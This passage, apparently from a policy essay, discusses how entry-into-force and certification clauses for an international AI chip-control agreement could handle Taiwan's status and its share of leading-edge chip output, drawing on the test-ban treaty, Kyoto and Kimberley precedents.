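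**A list of names.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. All 44 are able to ratify, but nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is still not in force after 30 years. The drafters chose the 44 from states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament. Taiwan had six power reactors but no seat at the conference, so it was not on the list. If the drafters had used reactors as the only criterion and included Taiwan, the treaty would have required a ratification from Taiwan that the UN would refuse to accept.

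A treaty's entry into force can depend on a share of output, as it did for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36.1%, decided not to ratify, the protocol could not meet that threshold without Russia, which had 17.4%, because the remaining industrialised countries had only 46.5%. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force three months later.

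The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without its largest emitter because that country accounted for well under half of the total, but a chip agreement could not take effect without Taiwan while Taiwan made 90% of advanced chips. If Taiwan's share fell to 85% by 2030, as Kung expects for the newest processes, other countries could together reach at most 15%.

Drafters might try to make the percentage threshold workable by counting only the output of states that can ratify, much as Kyoto counted only industrialised countries' emissions. The threshold would then be half of the 10% of leading-edge chips made outside Taiwan, or 5% of the world total. The United States could bring the agreement into force alone, with the other 95% still uncontrolled.

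The clause could also fail in the opposite direction if the depositary treated Taiwan as part of China. China's ratification would then count for 91% and bring the agreement into force at once, even though China's government cannot inspect any TSMC plant in Taiwan.

**Certified controls.** The third clause avoids both problems because it counts plants that are actually under control and ignores whose territory they are on. It still needs some ratifications. Otherwise the agreement could start once the plants in Taiwan had certificates, before the United States or China had accepted any limits of its own. A suitable clause might read:

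> This Agreement enters into force 90 days after the United States, China and ten other States have ratified it, provided that certified controls then apply at plants that made at least 90% of leading-edge chips in the preceding four quarters.

This clause requires Taiwan's cooperation but not its ratification. If Taipei kept inspectors out, the certified share could not exceed 10%. Taiwan could therefore keep the agreement from taking effect, just as a named ratifier could, and could use that power to bargain for a vote or a promise of chipmaking equipment. China might object to this, although any agreement that actually limited TSMC would give Taipei some leverage.

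### Who would certify, and on what evidence

Chip plants have to be certified before the AI agreement enters into force, when its technical body does not yet exist. Signatories could set up a preparatory commission to certify them, as signatories of the test-ban treaty did for that treaty in 1996. The test-ban commission has built a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions and has certified about 300 of the network's stations and laboratories.

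The decision should not rest with the United States or China alone. A seven-member panel could have two members nominated by Washington, two by Beijing and three by the other signatories, and require five votes to issue a certificate. Neither government's nominees could then issue or block a certificate without support from other members. Beijing would be giving up a veto, so it would want full access to the evidence and a right to challenge a certificate before arbitrators.

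The panel would need four kinds of evidence for each plant:

1. **Law.** Someone with real authority over the plant can limit its production, license its shipments and punish false records. In Taiwan this would mean an act of parliament like the one in the outline declaration. American export rules, with their gap for direct shipments to American buyers, would not be enough.
2. **Figures.** At least two quarters of the plant's production records have passed inspectors' checks against packaging records and machine deliveries.
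3. **Access.** Inspectors have visited the plant, including at least once without notice.
4. **Enforcement.** The authorities have shown that they use their powers, for example by refusing a permit or correcting a false report.

The panel would also need the world total to work out percentages, and producers outside the agreement might not report their output. The panel could estimate much of this from sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but SMIC has made 7 nm chips without them, so China's output would need a separate estimate. A 50% error in that estimate would hardly matter with China at 1% of the total, but it could determine whether the agreement met its threshold if China's share rose to 10%.

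The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds offers a modest precedent for certifying Taiwan in this way. It does not count Taiwan as a participant, but it recognises that the "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" meets its minimum requirements, so participants may trade diamonds with Taiwan. China belongs to the scheme, which decides by consensus, so it has evidently tolerated this arrangement. Rough diamonds are far less important to Beijing than TSMC, but the wording shows that a certificate can describe Taiwan's conduct without defining its political status.

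A chip certificate could avoid even that much description by naming only a plant, such as TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, and the controls in force there.

### When a certificate lapses

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of its parties falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The same would presumably apply to a threshold based on share of output, so the AI agreement would have to specify what happens if Taiwan stops cooperating.

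Suppose that every plant has a certificate and Taipei then refuses to admit inspectors to one that makes 8% of the world's leading-edge chips. The certified share falls to 92%, and the agreement can carry on while the members deal with that plant. If the plant makes 15%, the share falls to 85%, below the threshold. The members would then need a timetable:

| Time after the certificate lapses | Consequence |
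|---|---|
| Day 0 | The panel tells every member; all production limits continue |
| Day 60 | Members stop supplying new machines to the plant |
| Day 120 | Members may raise their own limits to match the plant's estimated excess output |
| Day 180 | If the total is still below 90%, any member may leave on 30 days' notice |

The delay would keep one refused visit from ending the agreement. It would also give TSMC up to six months to make extra accelerators, so the panel would need to keep collecting figures from suppliers and customers during the dispute.

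Certificates should last for a year, with a visit before each renewal. The agreement would have to distinguish a plant that failed its inspection from one the panel had not reviewed in time. If a certificate expired whenever the panel missed a deadline, any government that could delay the vote or the inspectors' travel could bring down the agreement without breaking a rule. If the panel is late, the certificate could instead continue for six months based on the plant's records.

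A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be the hardest case. Inspectors might be unable to reach the plants, and TSMC might soon run short of materials and stop production. If Taiwan's output fell to zero, the producers that had made the other 10% would account for all current output, and the certified share would appear to be 100%. Counting output over the preceding four quarters would prevent this for a while, because TSMC's earlier production would stay in the total. The agreement should also let members suspend it if one of them uses force against a certified plant or cuts off its supplies, though China would certainly ask whether that clause was aimed at it.
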